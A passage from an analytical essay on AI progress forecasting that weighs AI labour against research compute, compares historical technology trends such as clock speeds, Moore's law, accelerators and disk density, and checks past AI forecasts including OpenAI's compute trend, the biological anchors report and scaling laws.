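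Suppose effective labour tripled and research compute doubled. Labour contributes a factor of 3^0.55 = 1.83 and compute 2^0.45 = 1.37, which together give a 2.5-fold rise in research output. To divide the credit, take logarithms:

0.55 × ln 3 = 0.60 and 0.45 × ln 2 = 0.31, so labour's share is 0.60 / 0.92 = 66 per cent

| Labour | Research compute | Rise in output | Labour's share |
|---|---|---|---|
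| 3-fold | 2-fold | 2.5-fold | 66 per cent |
| 3-fold | 4-fold | 3.4-fold | 49 per cent |
| 2-fold | 2-fold | 2.0-fold | 55 per cent |
| 2-fold | 4-fold | 2.7-fold | 38 per cent |

If research compute quadruples, as OpenAI's total compute roughly did in 2024 and again in 2025, labour's share falls to about half even when labour triples. METR's figures, a twofold speed-up with 80 per cent of it from labour, imply that labour grew 2.7-fold and research compute only 1.4-fold. Labour's share also depends on the exponent, and in the first row it is 76 per cent with an exponent of 0.67 and 51 per cent with 0.4.

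Some of the labour is human. If Anthropic's staff grew 1.6-fold in the year, as OpenAI's has, then AI accounts for only 38 per cent of the rise in the first row and new employees for 28 per cent. But staff and compute grow every year, so AI's share also depends on whether we are explaining all of the year's progress or only its acceleration, which no estimate of the exponents can settle. Suppose that in an ordinary year compute doubles, staff grow 1.6-fold, and ideas become harder to find by just enough to cancel both, so that progress runs at a steady pace. If AI then raises labour growth to threefold and nothing else changes, the pace rises by (3/1.6)^0.55, or 1.4-fold. AI is responsible for all of that acceleration, even though it supplied only 38 per cent of the growth in inputs. METR asked about acceleration, which favours a higher share for AI than a breakdown of all the inputs would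 give.

The 2.5-fold rise also overstates the effect on capability, because it applies only to algorithms. *My picture of the present in AI* puts algorithmic progress at perhaps 60 to 80 per cent of all AI progress, with larger training runs and spending on data supplying the rest. If algorithms improved 2.5 times as fast and the rest stayed at the old pace, total progress would be 1.9 to 2.2 times as fast. That is close to METR's estimate, but the inputs here are illustrative, so the match is little evidence that they are right. Taking the staff surveys literally would give a much worse match, because labour 12 times as productive would raise research output 3.9-fold before counting any extra compute.

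OpenAI, by contrast, attributes the steep fall in its pretraining loss in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation, though it says AI contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. This counts against METR's estimate less than it may seem to. OpenAI's statement covers only pretraining, at a different company, while METR's estimate covers Anthropic's overall benchmark scores, which also reflect reinforcement learning and are likely to respond sooner to a rise in engineering speed. A pretraining advance may take years of research to reach a finished model, so gains in 2026 would partly reflect work done before AI could help much. OpenAI published no figures for the split, and Anthropic redacted most of METR's evidence, so the published evidence can't convince someone who doubts either attribution.

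OpenAI expects the mix to change, perhaps abruptly. Its staff had been testing models on open mathematics problems for more than a year when it moved to a stronger pretrained model, and its models then began to produce groundbreaking results. OpenAI thinks a similar burst of advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027. A smooth feedback model would not predict such a jump, because it assumes that AI's contribution to research rises gradually with capability.

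### If compute growth slows

The two readings of the past year lead to different forecasts once compute growth slows. Both explain the 2.5-fold rise in research output. In one, labour tripled and research compute doubled. In the other, labour doubled and research compute grew 3.3-fold, which puts labour's share of the rise at 42 per cent. Both forecasts assume that labour grows as much again next year and that ideas become 1.6 times as hard to find. The last two columns also assume that the time horizon starts at 40 hours, doubles every four months at today's pace of research, and grows faster or slower in step with that pace.

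| Research compute next year | Pace after a year, if labour led | Pace after a year, if compute led | Work-year horizon, if labour led | Work-year horizon, if compute led |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows as before | 1.6 times today's | 1.6 times | 16 months | 16 months |
| Grows half as fast (in log units) | 1.3 times | 1.2 times | 18 months | 19 months |
| Stops growing | 1.1 times | 0.9 times | 20 months | 25 months |

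Whether labour or compute has been the main driver of progress barely affects the forecast date of a work-year horizon, unless compute stops growing altogether. It matters more for the direction of the trend. With flat compute, progress keeps accelerating if labour was the main driver and starts to slow if compute was, and the gap between the two forecasts widens every year.

The table is too favourable to the reading in which labour led, because it assumes that AI labour can triple without more chips, even though AI researchers run on chips. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August, and they draw on the same stock of compute as the experiments. Suppose labour tripled because agents had twice as much compute and did 1.5 times as much with each unit of it. If compute stopped growing, labour would rise only 1.5-fold,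 and the pace after a year would be 1.5^0.55 / 1.6, or about 0.8 times today's. That is slower than in the compute-led case, where the table assumes that labour still doubles.

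## Whether trends in other technologies outlasted their drivers

Extending the overall trend makes sense if new drivers usually take over as old ones fade. AI's record is too short to test this assumption well, since METR's time-horizon data begin in 2019. Several other technologies have records of 40 years or more, and for some, engineers published numerical forecasts shortly before a driver stopped producing gains.

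### Clock speeds

A processor's clock rate is the number of cycles it runs each second. For decades chipmakers raised it by shrinking transistors. The chips did not overheat, because of a regularity that the engineer Robert Dennard described in 1974. The power a transistor uses is proportional to

capacitance × voltage² × clock rate

where capacitance measures how much charge the transistor has to move each time it switches. Suppose a new generation of chips makes every dimension 0.7 times as long. Capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their old values, and the transistor can switch 1/0.7, or 1.43, times as fast. Its power falls to 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.43 = 0.49 of what it was, and its area falls to 0.7² = 0.49. The power per square millimetre therefore stays the same, although the clock runs faster and the chip holds twice as many transistors. Engineers call this Dennard scaling. If the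 voltage stops falling, each transistor uses as much power as before in half the area, so the power density doubles with every generation.

Clock rates rose almost 40 per cent a year from 1986 to 2003 and less than 2 per cent a year after that, according to *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2019), the opening chapter of John Hennessy and David Patterson's computer architecture textbook.

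Forecasters in 2001 had only seen clock speeds rise steeply. Gelsinger (2001), in *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, told a chip conference on Intel's behalf that microprocessors in 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (2001), or ITRS, a set of 15-year targets agreed on by chip industry experts, had 11.5 GHz for 2010. Gelsinger repeated the 30 GHz figure in March 2002, according to Route Fifty's *Intel exec* (2002). He had halved it by the time Intel was about to launch a 3 GHz chip, according to IT World Canada. Around 2010, the fastest Intel chips in the textbook's chart ran at 3.2 to 3.4 GHz.

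| Forecast for 2010 | Clock rate | Compared with 3.4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| Gelsinger, February 2001 | 20–30 GHz | 6 to 9 times too high |
| ITRS, 2001 | 11.5 GHz | 3.4 times too high |
| Gelsinger, March 2002 | 30 GHz | 9 times too high |
| Gelsinger, shortly before the 3 GHz chip | 15 GHz | 4.4 times too high |

Gelsinger's 2001 paper showed that power would become prohibitive if the old trends continued, and proposed putting several processors on one chip. Its forecast of 20 to 30 GHz may partly reflect an earlier underestimate. In 1989 Intel had extrapolated 20 years of data to predict a clock rate of just over 250 MHz for 2000, but the ITRS put the actual rate in 2001 at about 1.7 GHz. Gelsinger presented the new forecast as similarly bold. The transistor forecast from the same page was about right. Intel's newest processor had 1.17 billion transistors when the textbook's 2010 edition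 appeared.

The roadmap came closer because its contributors looked at the inputs separately. Kahng, who chaired the roadmap's design group, explained in *ITRS-2001 Overview* (2002) that clock rates had doubled with each generation because transistors switched 1.4 times as fast and designers cut the work done in each cycle by another factor of 1.4. Designers had nearly exhausted the second gain, because a cycle has to last long enough for a signal to pass through a minimum number of gates. The roadmap therefore projected that clock rates would double about every three years until 2010, instead of every two.

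That forecast was still too high because the other input failed too. The roadmap had the supply voltage falling from 1.1 volts in 2001 to 0.6 in 2010, with the chip using 218 watts. Power rises with the square of the voltage, so at 1.1 volts the same chip could have run only at

11.5 × (0.6 / 1.1)² = 3.4 GHz

within the same power limit. That this equals the actual rate is partly luck, since the sum ignores leakage and assumes a high power limit. Still, a single assumption about voltage accounts for most of the error. As Horowitz (2014) explains, designers could no longer lower the voltage much because transistors with a low switching threshold leak too much current. Cheap, quiet air cooling also limited an office computer's processor to about 100 watts.

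Kahng's slides also show a pessimistic scenario from 2000, which assumed no further innovation in design. It projected a clock rate of 3.4 GHz for 2011, which was almost exactly right. But it projected 1.2 GHz for 2003, when Intel was already selling chips that ran at more than 3 GHz. Its growth rate was too low before the break and too high after it, and the two errors happened to cancel by 2011.

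The ITRS contributors warned that it would be a serious mistake to treat every number in the roadmap as certain. They marked in red the targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in manufacturing, many of which were due within five years. Anyone who read the clock table as a forecast overlooked this warning.

### Processor performance after 2003

Clock rate is one driver of how fast processors run programs. Hennessy (2019), in *The End of Moore's Law & Faster General Purpose Computing*, estimated that this speed grew 1.4-fold a year for more than 40 years, or about a million-fold in total. The clock rate rose about 1,300-fold over the period. Processors also handled longer numbers in one step (about 4-fold), ran more instructions in each cycle (10 to 20-fold) and gained more cores, the separate processors on one chip (32-fold). In natural logs, these four gains are 7.2, 1.4, 2.7 and 3.5, so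 the clock rate accounted for about half of the growth.

When clock speeds stalled, the industry switched drivers deliberately. Intel cancelled its high-performance single-processor projects in 2004, and its *Keynote Transcript* from that September records an executive presenting chips with two or more cores as the industry's next turning point. Such a substitution should keep total performance on its trend. The figures below come from *Fundamentals of Quantitative Design and Analysis* (2026), the current edition of the chapter, and measure performance on a standard set of programs.

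| Period | Growth per year | Log units per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1978–1986 | 25% | 0.22 | 3.1 years |
| 1986–2003 | 52% | 0.42 | 1.7 years |
| 2003–2011 | 23% | 0.21 | 3.3 years |
| 2011–2015 | 12% | 0.11 | 6.1 years |
| Since 2015 | 9% | 0.09 | 8.0 years |

Adding cores did not keep processor performance on its earlier trend. That trend had held for 17 years, from 1986 to 2003, but extending it to 2022 would have forecast a 2,900-fold gain, about 190 times the actual gain of about 15-fold. Extra cores help only with work that a program can split up. If 10 per cent of a task has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

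Even if programs could fully use every core, processors would still be far below the earlier clock-speed trend. Thompson (2020) extended the trend from 25 MHz in 1985 and 3 GHz in 2002 to get a chip of about 270 GHz in 2018. The actual 2018 chip had six cores at 4 GHz, or 24 GHz in total. That is a ninth to a twelfth of the extrapolated speed, depending on how one counts short bursts of higher speed.

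The growth rate after a trend breaks is also hard to measure at first. The textbook's 2019 edition put growth since 2015 at 3.5 per cent a year, and Thompson gave 4 per cent for 2015 to 2018. The 2026 edition puts growth since 2015 at 9 per cent. Anyone who used the 2019 estimate would have expected performance to double in 20 years instead of eight.

Transistor counts held up better than speed but also fell behind. Doubling every two years from the 1.17 billion in the 2010 edition would have given 106 billion in 2022. Apple's M2 processor of that year had 20 billion, a 17-fold rise in about 13 years, or a doubling every 3.2 years. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the slowdown, because the M2 is a laptop chip and manufacturers sold larger ones in 2022.

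Slower growth in ordinary processors also made specialised chips worthwhile. They cost a lot to design, and a buyer who waits can often get the same speed from the next general-purpose chip. Thompson calculated how many chips a buyer would need before a specialised design paid off. For a chip with a twofold speed advantage, the number was a million when general-purpose processors' performance per dollar grew 48 per cent a year, as it did until 2004, and 81,000 when it grew 8 per cent a year, as it did from 2008 to 2013. For a hundredfold advantage, the number fell from 83,000 to 15,000. Developers now train AI on specialised chips, so the end of one computing trend helped to start another on a different measure.

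### The rising cost of a steady trend

Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, held for nearly half a century while manufacturing methods changed repeatedly. That makes it look like the best case for extrapolating an overall trend even when its drivers change. But Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that keeping it going had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

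Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by adding up the research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing by the wages of highly educated workers. From 1971 to 2014, transistor counts grew steadily at about 35 per cent a year in log terms, while research effort grew 6.8 per cent a year, or 18-fold over the period. Progress per researcher therefore fell 6.8 per cent a year, halving every ten years. Their other industry-wide measures, which count different sets of spending, put the growth in effort between 8-fold and 26-fold. Even the lowest estimate implies a large increase in effort that the transistor trend alone does not show.

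The ideas equation from the input model shows how much that input mattered. In a steady state, λ/β is the growth rate of the technology divided by the growth rate of research effort, which here is 0.35 / 0.068, or about 5. If λ is 1 and effort had stayed at its 1971 level, annual growth in transistor counts would have fallen to

0.35 / (1 + 0.068 × 43) = 0.09

by 2014, a quarter of its actual rate. Transistor counts would have risen about 1,100-fold instead of 3.4 million-fold. The straight line on the log plot contained no sign of this dependence, because spending grew smoothly along with it.

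Crop yields have followed the same pattern at a slower pace. Average US yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, while research effort rose between 3-fold and more than 25-fold, depending on the crop and which research is included.

Bloom and colleagues also consider the possibility that each technology runs into diminishing returns but new ones keep overall growth going, as electricity did after steam. This is the substitution argument applied to a whole economy. They tested it with American productivity growth, which includes the gains from every new technology. Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, yet productivity growth ended up lower than in that decade, so new technologies did not remove the need for more and more research.

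### Particle accelerators

Physicists have used an overall trend line for accelerator energy since the 1950s. M. Stanley Livingston, who built the first cyclotron, plotted the energy of each new accelerator against the year it started up. *A New Dot on the Livingston Curve* (beamjockey, 2009) quotes his conclusion that energy rose tenfold every six years.

Each type of particle accelerator improved quickly and then levelled off. Sessler (1988) pointed out in *New Particle Acceleration Techniques* that only the envelope of these curves was exponential, so physicists would need new techniques to stay near it. The changeovers were smooth, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in particle accelerator performance* found no jump in particle energy equal to more than ten years of earlier progress.

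The usual version of the chart does not plot the energy of the beam. It plots the energy a particle would need to produce the same collision by hitting a stationary proton. When two beams of protons with energy E meet head-on, that equivalent energy is about

2E² / 0.938, with energies in GeV

where 0.938 GeV is the energy equivalent of a proton's mass. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva has a design energy of 7 TeV, or 7,000 GeV, per beam. Its equivalent energy is about 100,000 TeV, which is 15,000 times the energy of the beam. Colliding two beams, instead of firing one at a fixed target, therefore gave the curve a large boost that a chart of beam energy would not show.

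Livingston's rule, that accelerator energy rises tenfold every six years, gives 1,000 TeV in 1986 if it starts from about 1 MeV in 1932. At about that time, the Tevatron near Chicago collided beams of 0.9 TeV, equivalent to a 1,700 TeV beam hitting a stationary target, so the rule had worked for more than 50 years. By 2015 the rule gave 68 million TeV, but the LHC had reached the equivalent of 90,000 TeV, about 750 times less. Equivalent energy rose tenfold every 17 years between the two machines.

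Physicists had a design ready that would have kept the curve going. The Superconducting Super Collider in Texas was to collide beams of 20 TeV, equivalent to a single beam of about 850,000 TeV hitting a fixed target. Livingston's rule would not have reached that energy until around 2003. The US Congress cancelled the collider in 1993 as its estimated cost grew.

Electron accelerators show how vulnerable a narrower trend can be when it depends on one technology. A 1981 lecture, *What can we expect from future accelerators*, described exponential growth in the energy of electron–positron colliders but noted that storage rings had produced all of it. An electron in a ring loses energy as radiation, and the loss grows with the fourth power of its energy, so each step up becomes much more expensive. The last large ring of this kind reached 209 GeV in 2000, and nobody has built an electron–positron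 collider with a higher energy since.

### Disk drives and DNA sequencing

In *After Hard Drives* (2009), Kryder and Kim compared hard disks with the memory technologies that might replace them by 2020. They assumed that disk storage density would keep growing at its existing pace of about 40 per cent a year. According to The Register (2014), Mark Kryder, a former chief technology officer of Seagate, the largest disk maker, forecast that a 2.5-inch drive with two platters (the discs that hold the data) would store more than 40 TB in 2020.

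At 40 per cent a year, density rises 40-fold in 11 years, so the forecast of about 20 TB per platter in 2020 implies about 0.5 TB in 2009 and 2.7 TB in 2014. The Register found that 2.5-inch drives still had 0.5 TB per platter in November 2014, with a few at 0.6 or 0.67 TB. By 2020 the best 2.5-inch platters held about 1 TB, a twentieth of the forecast.

The industry had good reason to expect another switch in recording method. Anderson (2009), in *Hard Drive Directions*, a set of Seagate slides, projects the 40 per cent growth continuing to 2020 and marks as "broken" an earlier physical limit that researchers had once thought would stop progress. At the time, disks recorded bits standing upright in the magnetic layer instead of lying flat, and Anderson expected that method to last until density reached 0.5 to 1 terabit per square inch. After that, the projection relied on heating the disk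 with a laser during recording, or on storing each bit in its own magnetic island.

The forecast treated two laboratory methods as if they were already on the market, and neither arrived in time. DSHR (2016), a blog on long-term data storage, reported that the industry seemed ready to delay them again, and that 20 TB drives were due by 2020. Those are full-size drives with many more platters than the drive in Kryder's example.

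Buyers who only wanted to store data on a phone saw a different trend. An article in *Scientific American* predicted that small hard drives would replace flash memory in phones and cameras, but The Register points out that flash replaced the small drives instead.

A change of technology temporarily sped up the fall in DNA sequencing costs. The cost of reading a human genome fell from about $100 million in 2001 to about $10 million in 2007, or 0.4 natural log units a year. Laboratories then adopted machines that read millions of DNA fragments in parallel, and the cost fell to about $10,000 by 2011, or 1.7 natural log units a year. It took about five more years to reach $1,000, which is close to the original pace. Extrapolating the recent trend would have greatly overestimated future costs in 2007 and greatly underestimated them in 2011.

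### How often trends break

These cases are famous, so they do not give a base rate. The largest attempt at one is the *Discontinuous progress investigation* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. It examined 38 technological trends and defined a substantial discontinuity as at least ten years of progress, at the earlier rate, arriving at once. It found one or more in 20 of the trends, and jumps worth at least a century in 15. Those figures probably overstate how common jumps are, because AI Impacts looked for technologies where it expected jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) concentrates on the ten events that clearly departed from an established trend and were each worth more than a century of progress.

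The study also counts only jumps. It omits trends that slowed, such as clock rates and disk density, and changes of slope without a jump, so forecasters cannot use it to estimate how often a trend outlasts its driver.

The growth rate in the textbook's performance series changed four times between 1978 and 2022, or once every 11 years on average. If such changes arrive at random at that rate, the chance of at least one in any ten years is about 60 per cent. One of the four changes nearly doubled the growth rate, two roughly halved it and the last cut it by about a quarter. The 60 per cent estimate is rough, because it comes from one technology and the boundaries between periods were drawn afterwards, but the changes were much more frequent than the reputation of Moore's law would suggest.

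Technology trends' reputation for lasting is a product of selection. Suppose 100 technologies each follow a straight line, and each has a 5 per cent chance a year of breaking from it. After 40 years, about 13 are still straight. A forecaster who looks only at those 13 sees four decades without a break and may conclude that breaks are rare, although each trend still has a 5 per cent chance of breaking the next year. People cite Moore's law as proof that trends last because it is one that lasted. The trend in clock rates looked just as good in 2001 but later broke, and it is less well known.

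### What separated the cases

| Trend | Pace before the break | Pace after | What was available to replace the old driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | Almost 40% a year | Under 2% a year | Nothing |
| Processor performance | 52% a year | 23%, then 12% and 9% | More cores, useful only for work that splits up |
| Accelerator energy | Tenfold every 6 years | Tenfold every 17 years | A larger machine, which Congress cancelled |
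| Disk density | About 40% a year | About 6% a year | Methods still in the laboratory |
| Cost of sequencing | Down 0.4 log units a year | Down 1.7, then about 0.5 | Machines already on sale |

Trends in broad measures held up better than trends in narrow ones when their drivers changed. Designers could raise program speed in several ways besides raising the clock rate, and physicists could raise collision energy without raising beam energy in proportion. Breadth was not enough by itself, since growth in processor performance, a broad measure, still halved. The new driver also has to improve most of what the measure covers, and extra cores did not because many programs could not use them.

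A replacement that already worked was a much better sign that a trend would continue than one that was only planned. Parallel sequencing machines were already on the market when the sequencing trend steepened. The disk industry had two named successor technologies and a record of beating predicted limits, but its forecast was still wrong by a factor of 20. For AI, this supports forecasts that extended the trend in late 2024, when reasoning models were already on sale, more than forecasts that rely on a method no developer has yet used at scale.

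A trend can depend on rising spending that the trend line doesn't show. Chip companies increased their research effort for four decades, but Congress stopped paying for a larger particle accelerator. AI developers are raising their spending much faster than chip companies did. The research effort behind Moore's law took 43 years to grow 18-fold. OpenAI expected to spend three times as much on compute in 2026 as in 2025, and at that pace an 18-fold increase takes less than three years. Compute spending and research effort are different inputs, but a trend that needs such fast growth will strain budgets much sooner than Moore's law did.

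## AI forecasts that relied on a single scaling law

Several AI forecasts are now old enough to check in the same way as the chip industry's. The best-known forecasts from 2018 to 2024 depended mainly on the compute used to train the largest models. Some extrapolated the growth in that compute, and others addressed what would happen when the growth ended.

### OpenAI's compute trend

OpenAI's "AI and Compute", published in May 2018, estimated the compute used in well-known training runs since AlexNet, the 2012 image classifier that set off the deep learning boom. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. The compute used in the largest runs had doubled every 3.4 months, or grown 11.5-fold a year.

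OpenAI thought the trend could last several more years because the hardware for the largest runs cost only a few million dollars, while the world spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware. It also cautioned that past trends cannot show how long growth will last. Its co-founder Greg Brockman was less guarded before Congress that June. He said in *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman* that OpenAI expected the trend to continue and that existing technology allowed substantial increases in compute every year for at least five years.

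*Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) estimated how long developers could afford the growth in training compute. AlphaGo Zero had cost about $10 million, and if the trend continued, the cost of the largest run would rise tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. A company willing to spend $20 billion on one experiment would reach that limit in about four years, and a government willing to spend $200 billion would reach its limit in five or six. Much cheaper specialised chips might add three or four years. Carey therefore gave the trend at most 3.5 to 10 more years and called Brockman's prediction of five years bold.

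The 3.4-month doubling trend ended almost immediately. *AI and Compute trend isn't predictive of what is happening* found that the largest training run doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, after about ten doublings in the previous three years. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* (2024) estimates that growth slowed around 2018 to 4.2-fold a year. Over the five years of Brockman's forecast, that is a 1,300-fold increase, compared with about 200,000-fold under the 3.4-month trend. Brockman was right that compute would rise substantially every year, but the trend overestimated the five-year increase by a factor of more than 100.

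Part of the error came from the last points on OpenAI's chart. Epoch AI excludes AlphaGo Zero and AlphaGo Master from its main estimate because most of their compute went on simulating games. Including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Epoch AI also suggests, without much confidence, that early deep learning experiments were small compared with the hardware available, so researchers could scale up quickly until they needed large dedicated clusters. If so, OpenAI extrapolated a growth rate that came from a temporary catch-up phase.

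In early 2019, Garfinkel argued in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* that the same data could be a reason to expect slower progress. As *On AI and Compute* summarises his argument, if recent advances had needed such huge increases in compute, more compute would help less than people thought, and nobody could keep up the increases anyway. In the accounting identity, the faster compute had grown for a given rate of progress, the lower compute's elasticity must have been. The argument is sound for compute but gives no forecast for the other inputs.

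### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, published a much more elaborate forecast, known as the biological anchors report. It estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that can do most of the work people do remotely. The method had three steps:

- Estimate how much compute the training would take, using several biological comparisons. The smaller ones started from the computing power of a human brain, and the largest from all the computation in animal brains over evolutionary history, about 10^45 calculations. The median was about 10^35.
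- Estimate how fast effective compute would grow through spending, cheaper chips and better algorithms.
- Find the date at which the second quantity reaches the first.

Training GPT-3, the largest language model of the time, had taken about 10^23 calculations, 12 orders of magnitude fewer than Cotra estimated transformative AI would need. Her central date for transformative AI was around 2050.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) checked the inputs to Cotra's forecast against later data that John Crox compiled from Epoch AI in 2025. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Spending and chip prices were fairly close to the forecast. The main error was in algorithmic progress, which Cotra put at about 1.3-fold a year and Epoch AI measured at 3-fold. On a log scale, this error accounts for about three quarters of the gap between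 3.6 and 10.7.

Cotra's main source on algorithmic progress was a study by Hernandez and Brown, which found that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, halving every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower halving time of two and a half years, reasoning that many researchers had worked directly on that benchmark, while nobody could yet optimise for transformative AI. This adjustment was in the wrong direction, because later research showed, according to Astral Codex Ten, that algorithms improve much more slowly on easy tasks, where researchers have already found the simple gains, than on hard ones. Matching AlexNet was an easy task by 2019. Cotra said that algorithmic progress had received the least time of any part of the model.

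Growth of twelve orders of magnitude takes 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and 12 years at 10.7-fold. This calculation holds the growth rate constant, which Cotra did not, so it does not reproduce the date of 2050. Still, the ten-year difference accounts for most of the forecast's error.

The later figure may also be too low. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) notes that the threefold estimate covers pretraining up to 2023. Using the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each level of capability with the least training compute, it finds that the compute needed fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year. That measure includes reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining, so it combines the effect of a new driver with that of better algorithms. Anyone who put 60-fold into Cotra's model as a lasting rate would be projecting forward a gain that came partly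 from the switch to a new driver.

Cotra (2022) revised the forecast in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, giving transformative AI a 15 per cent chance by 2030, 35 per cent by 2036 and 60 per cent by 2050. The median moved from 2050 to 2040 (Stein-Perlman, 2022, *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*). Cotra's main reasons were a lower bar for what counts as transformative, the possibility of training AI on short tasks, and surprisingly fast progress. The forecast moved in the right direction, but mostly because Cotra had lowered that bar.

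Tom Davidson's 2023 successor to the report added AI's contribution to its own research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043, but kept the slow growth of inputs. *Takeoff speeds update crunch time* puts growth in effective compute at about 12-fold a year, compared with about 2.5-fold in Davidson's original model. Crox found that the model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers. Davidson had also guessed that investors would recognise AI's potential around 2034, which Astral Codex Ten considered far too late even in 2023.

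Some critics had noticed the weakness early. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that a complicated model could depend on one or two poorly researched parameters, such as algorithmic progress. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, thought the model was overconfident because it used single values where it should have used distributions. Cotra's model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's median forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about AI risk, argued that if the existing approach would pay off only in the 2050s, researchers would find a better one sooner. This substitution argument led him to expect earlier dates than Cotra did, without estimating inputs.

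### How long the trend could last

By January 2022 the question was whether the 2018 trend had any time left. Lohn and Musser (2022), in *AI and Compute*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), extended the 3.4-month doubling and priced it at Google's cloud rates. The largest training run would have cost about $450 million at the end of 2021. It would then have cost as much as:

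- the National Ignition Facility, a $3.5 billion laser laboratory, by October 2022
- the search for the Higgs boson, at $13 billion, by May 2023
- a year of the Apollo programme, scaled to today's economy, by October 2024
- the entire output of the United States by June 2026

Falling compute prices would have extended the trend only slightly, to May 2027 if a dollar bought twice as much compute every two years. The supply of chips set a similar limit, because by the end of 2025 one model would have needed every accelerator in every data centre for three years. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two or three years at the latest, if it had not broken already.

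Forecasters had evidence that growth in training compute had slowed. GPT-3 used about 3,600 petaflop/s-days of compute (one is 10^15 calculations a second for a day), compared with 20,000 on the trend line at its release. Extending the line to GPT-4's release in March 2023 gives about 1.7 × 10^27 calculations, about 80 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4. CSET's *Summary of Scaling AI* later confirmed that compute for the largest models was growing more slowly in the early 2020s than in the 2010s.

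Lohn and Musser correctly predicted that growth in training compute would slow, but it slowed before reaching the limits they had calculated, which were a national budget and the world's stock of chips. GPT-3 had cost between $1.7 million and $4.6 million to train, and when growth slowed, the largest runs were still hundreds of times cheaper than the projects on their list.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what would happen once compute growth slowed. They expected better algorithms and hardware to keep progress going, but thought these were unlikely to make up fully for the slowdown. Their evidence was that algorithms had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet 25-fold between 2012 and 2018, while the compute used had grown 300,000-fold. Relying on the AlexNet figure made Cotra's date too late and their own forecast too pessimistic about what could replace compute. Lohn and Musser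 also took GPT-4's slow arrival as a sign that OpenAI had turned from larger models to adapting GPT-3 for products. GPT-4 came out 14 months later, trained with more than 60 times GPT-3's compute.

### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Both Cotra and Lohn and Musser used scaling laws that Jared Kaplan and colleagues had published with OpenAI in 2020. Besides predicting pretraining loss, these laws told developers how to divide a compute budget between a larger model and more text. The budget is roughly

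compute = 6 × parameters × tokens

because each token takes about two calculations per parameter on the way through the model and four more on the way back, when training adjusts the parameters. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives 3.2 × 10^23, close to Epoch AI's estimate.

According to the 2020 scaling laws, most of any extra compute should go into a larger model. Lohn and Musser calculated that training a model with 17.5 trillion parameters would need 7,600 GPUs for a year, and one with 100 trillion would need 83,000. Their estimates imply that compute rises with parameters to the power of about 1.37, and training text with parameters to the power of only 0.37. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al.) found that training text should grow in proportion to parameters, which means compute rises with the square of the number of parameters.

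| | 2020 laws | 2022 correction |
|---|---|---|
| Tenfold compute: growth in parameters | 5.4-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Tenfold compute: growth in text | 1.9-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Best model for 3.9 × 10^25 calculations | 17.5 trillion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 570 billion parameters, 11 trillion tokens |

The last row uses Lohn and Musser's forecast for GPT-4, which they defined as a model 100 times the size of GPT-3. The correction assumes about 20 tokens per parameter. Their compute figure was within a factor of two of Epoch AI's later estimate, but this was partly luck, because a developer following the 2022 rule would have used the same compute to train a model one-thirtieth the size on 30 times as much text.

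The correction could move Cotra's forecast in either direction, depending on what the forecaster holds fixed. A comment under *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, evidently by Cotra, explains that the 2020 report assumed the text a model needs grows with its parameters to the power of 0.8, whereas Chinchilla put the power at 1. A model 100 times as large therefore needs 100 times as much text instead of 40, and so 2.5 times as much compute. A forecaster who fixes the size of the model, for example by comparing it with a brain, should expect a later date. One who fixes the pretraining loss should expect an earlier date, because the new rule reaches any given loss with less compute. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, a factor of 2.5 shifts the date by less than five months in either direction, so the mistake in the scaling law mattered far less than the mistake about algorithms.

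The 2022 rule made text a scarcer input. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, cites an estimate of 300 trillion tokens of text in the world, against about 15 trillion used by leading models. Under the rule, training text grows with the square root of compute, so 20 times as much text allows 400 times as much compute, or almost four years of growth at fivefold a year. Text would run out sooner if much of it is of poor quality.

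### The end of pretraining gains

After GPT-4, many people expected OpenAI to train a much larger GPT-5 within a couple of years. According to Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it*, most observers thought there was enough text for at least one more generation of models and probably two. In late 2023 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, described the data situation as "still quite good".

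In November 2024 The Information, Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI's Orion, its planned successor to GPT-4, had improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. They also reported that Google's next Gemini model had fallen short of internal expectations and that Anthropic had delayed Claude 3.5 Opus. Sutskever, who had left OpenAI to found a startup, told Reuters that the age of scaling was over and that everyone was looking for the next thing.

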